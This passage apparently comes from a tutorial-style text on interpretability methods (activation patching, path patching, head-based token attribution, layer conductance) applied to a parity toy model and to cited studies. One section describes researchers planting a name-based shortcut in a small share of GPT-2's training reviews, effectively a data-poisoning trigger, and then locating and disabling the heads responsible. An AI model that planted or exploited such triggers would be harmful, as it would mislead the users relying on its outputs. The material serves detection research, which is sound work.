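Activation patching keeps the head but replaces its output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes to match the second input. Suppose the first list is 7, 4, 12, 3, 8 and the second is 8, 4, 12, 3, 8. The parity head from the worked example outputs 0.868 on the first list and −0.934 on the second. Copying −0.934 into the first run flips the answer from "odd" to "even". Since the lists differ only in the first integer, the head's output must carry information about that integer, and the answer depends on that information.

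If the second list differed in all five integers, the result would show only that the head carries something relevant. *Represented Is Not Computed* therefore paired each example with others that differed in one of three inputs. Some of its experiments were stricter and replaced only the keys and values of one token as seen from the output position.

As with replacement, a successful patch from a list with a different first integer doesn't show whether the model uses the shortcut or computes the sum. Repeating the patch with lists that differ in one of the other integers helps to tell these apart. If the head is part of the shortcut, copying its output from those lists should not change the answer. Chou and Hoang's patching between the two kinds of list shows whether a head transfers performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one integer.

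If patching an activation doesn't change the output, that is only weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patched one position at a time in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. With a single test example, copying the activation at the test-label position restored the original output completely, and none of the other 264 positions did. With 64 test examples, no position restored much, and the best one wasn't the label position. The paper attributes this to the relevant signal being distributed over many examples. In a small parity model, the first integer's parity could likewise reach the answer by several routes, so patching one of them might change very little.

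### A case with an inserted shortcut

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) combined several of these tests in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, using a shortcut whose effect they knew in advance. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In a small part of the training data, they replaced actors' names so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. This shortcut depends on a token's identity rather than its position, but it raises the same question of whether a head's attention affects the answer.

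When the names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When they appeared in 1%, the model got almost every review altered in these ways wrong.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. This method copies an activation only to chosen later components. They replaced the actor with a random name of the same length and gender and measured the change in the difference between the two labels' scores. Head 2 in layer 11 had the largest direct effect, followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. Head 2 attended more to the shortcut name than to random names, and its output pushed more strongly towards a label. Feed-forward layers, mainly the first, had prepared the information the heads used.

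They also tested whether this pathway was enough to produce the shortcut. In reviews with a random name, they inserted only the activations that the "negative" actor's name had produced along the pathway. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the actor's name was in the text, so the pathway accounts for a little over half of the effect.

From these findings Eshuijs and colleagues built a measure called head-based token attribution. It first selects the heads $\mathcal{H}$ whose outputs noticeably favour one label. Each token $i$ then gets the score

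$$\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} a^{(h)}_{Ti}\;\mathrm{LD}\!\left(x_i W^{(h)}_{VO}\right),$$

where $a^{(h)}_{Ti}$ is the attention weight from the last position $T$ to token $i$, and $x_i$ is the vector that enters the head's layer at that token. $W^{(h)}_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. $\mathrm{LD}$ is the difference between the two labels' scores that the resulting vector would produce if it went straight to the unembedding. The first factor comes from the QK circuit and the second from the OV circuit.

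That second factor separates a shortcut from a sink, because a token with a value of zero scores 0 however strongly the head attends to it. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that attention scores alone can mislead a search for shortcuts, citing earlier work that found redundant information can bias the scores.

The researchers compared how well their measure and two established ones, LIME and Integrated Gradients, tell the shortcut name from a random name. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered versions of the input, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The new measure and LIME separated the names about equally well when the researchers could choose the best threshold, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. The new measure's scores for the two kinds of name were further apart, which makes it easier to set a threshold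 in advance. The new measure also needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

Misleading names reduced accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 when the selected heads were zeroed. Zeroing these heads changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. This is strong evidence that the shortcut depended on them, although Eshuijs and colleagues caution that heads in later layers can compensate for removed heads.

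The attribution measure would need care in a parity model. It scores positions, but a position's vector may contain information from earlier tokens. Under a causal mask, the vector at the first integer can't contain anything about the other four, but the vector at the fifth could contain the first one's parity if a first-layer head had copied it there. The measure would then credit the fifth position. It also follows only the direct route from a head to the labels, so it could miss the shortcut entirely in a one-layer model whose feed-forward part turns the head's output into the answer.

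### Measuring influence on predictions

One can also measure how much each position contributes to a prediction in every layer, without tracing particular heads. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) does this for four language models, from GPT-2 to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. It doesn't use attention weights because earlier studies had found that they don't reliably reflect a token's contribution to the output.

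Their method, layer conductance, increases the input embeddings gradually from zero to their real values and adds up how much of the resulting change in the output passes through each position:

$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_{d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}} \,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\; d\alpha .$$

Here $f$ is the score of the next token, $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the vector at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (empty input) to 1 (real input). To separate position from wording, Rahimi and colleagues moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so every word they counted appeared once at each of the ten positions.

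The resulting profiles were almost the same for all texts, even one with its words in random order (correlations exceeded 0.99). If influence were distributed evenly across the ten positions, any two would have 20% of the total. In early layers, the last two positions had 30% to 40%, and in the final layer the last position had nearly all the influence. The share of the first two positions peaked in early layers, at over 25% in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, and was lower in later layers.

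Part of this trend follows from the architecture. A causal model predicts from the vector at the last position, so all influence must pass through that position by the end, wherever the information came from. Likewise, once a head in a parity model has copied the first integer's parity to END, conductance in later layers would be concentrated at END under both the shortcut and the sum rule. To find out which integer matters, one would have to measure influence before the heads have moved the information, ideally at the embeddings.

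The rotating window also works well on lists of integers. If we repeatedly move the first integer of 7, 4, 12, 3, 9 to the end until each integer has been first, we get five lists with the same sum. The sum rule gives "odd" for all five, while the first-integer shortcut gives "odd" for three and "even" for two.

### Combining attention with a test of the answer

The first-token weight and the replacement test together have four possible outcomes. In the table, the replacement changes the first element of an anti-shortcut list from odd to even or from even to odd. A weight counts as high if it is well above the value for uniform attention. If the input begins with START, the weight on START needs a separate entry.

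| First-token weight | The answer changes with the first element | The answer doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| High | Shortcut | Sink |
| Low | Low-weight shortcut | No evidence of either |

Chou and Hoang's one-layer, one-head models trained at $r = 0.9$ are candidates for the low-weight shortcut, since their average $p_0$ never exceeded 0.100.

The two shortcut entries are valid only if the answer does not depend on the other elements, because the answer of a model that sums correctly also depends on the first element. On the anti-shortcut list 7, 4, 12, 3, 8, changing 7 to 8 moves the sum rule's answer from "even" to "odd" and the shortcut's from "odd" to "even", though only the sum rule's answers are correct. Changing the last integer from 8 to 9 instead affects only the sum rule's answer.
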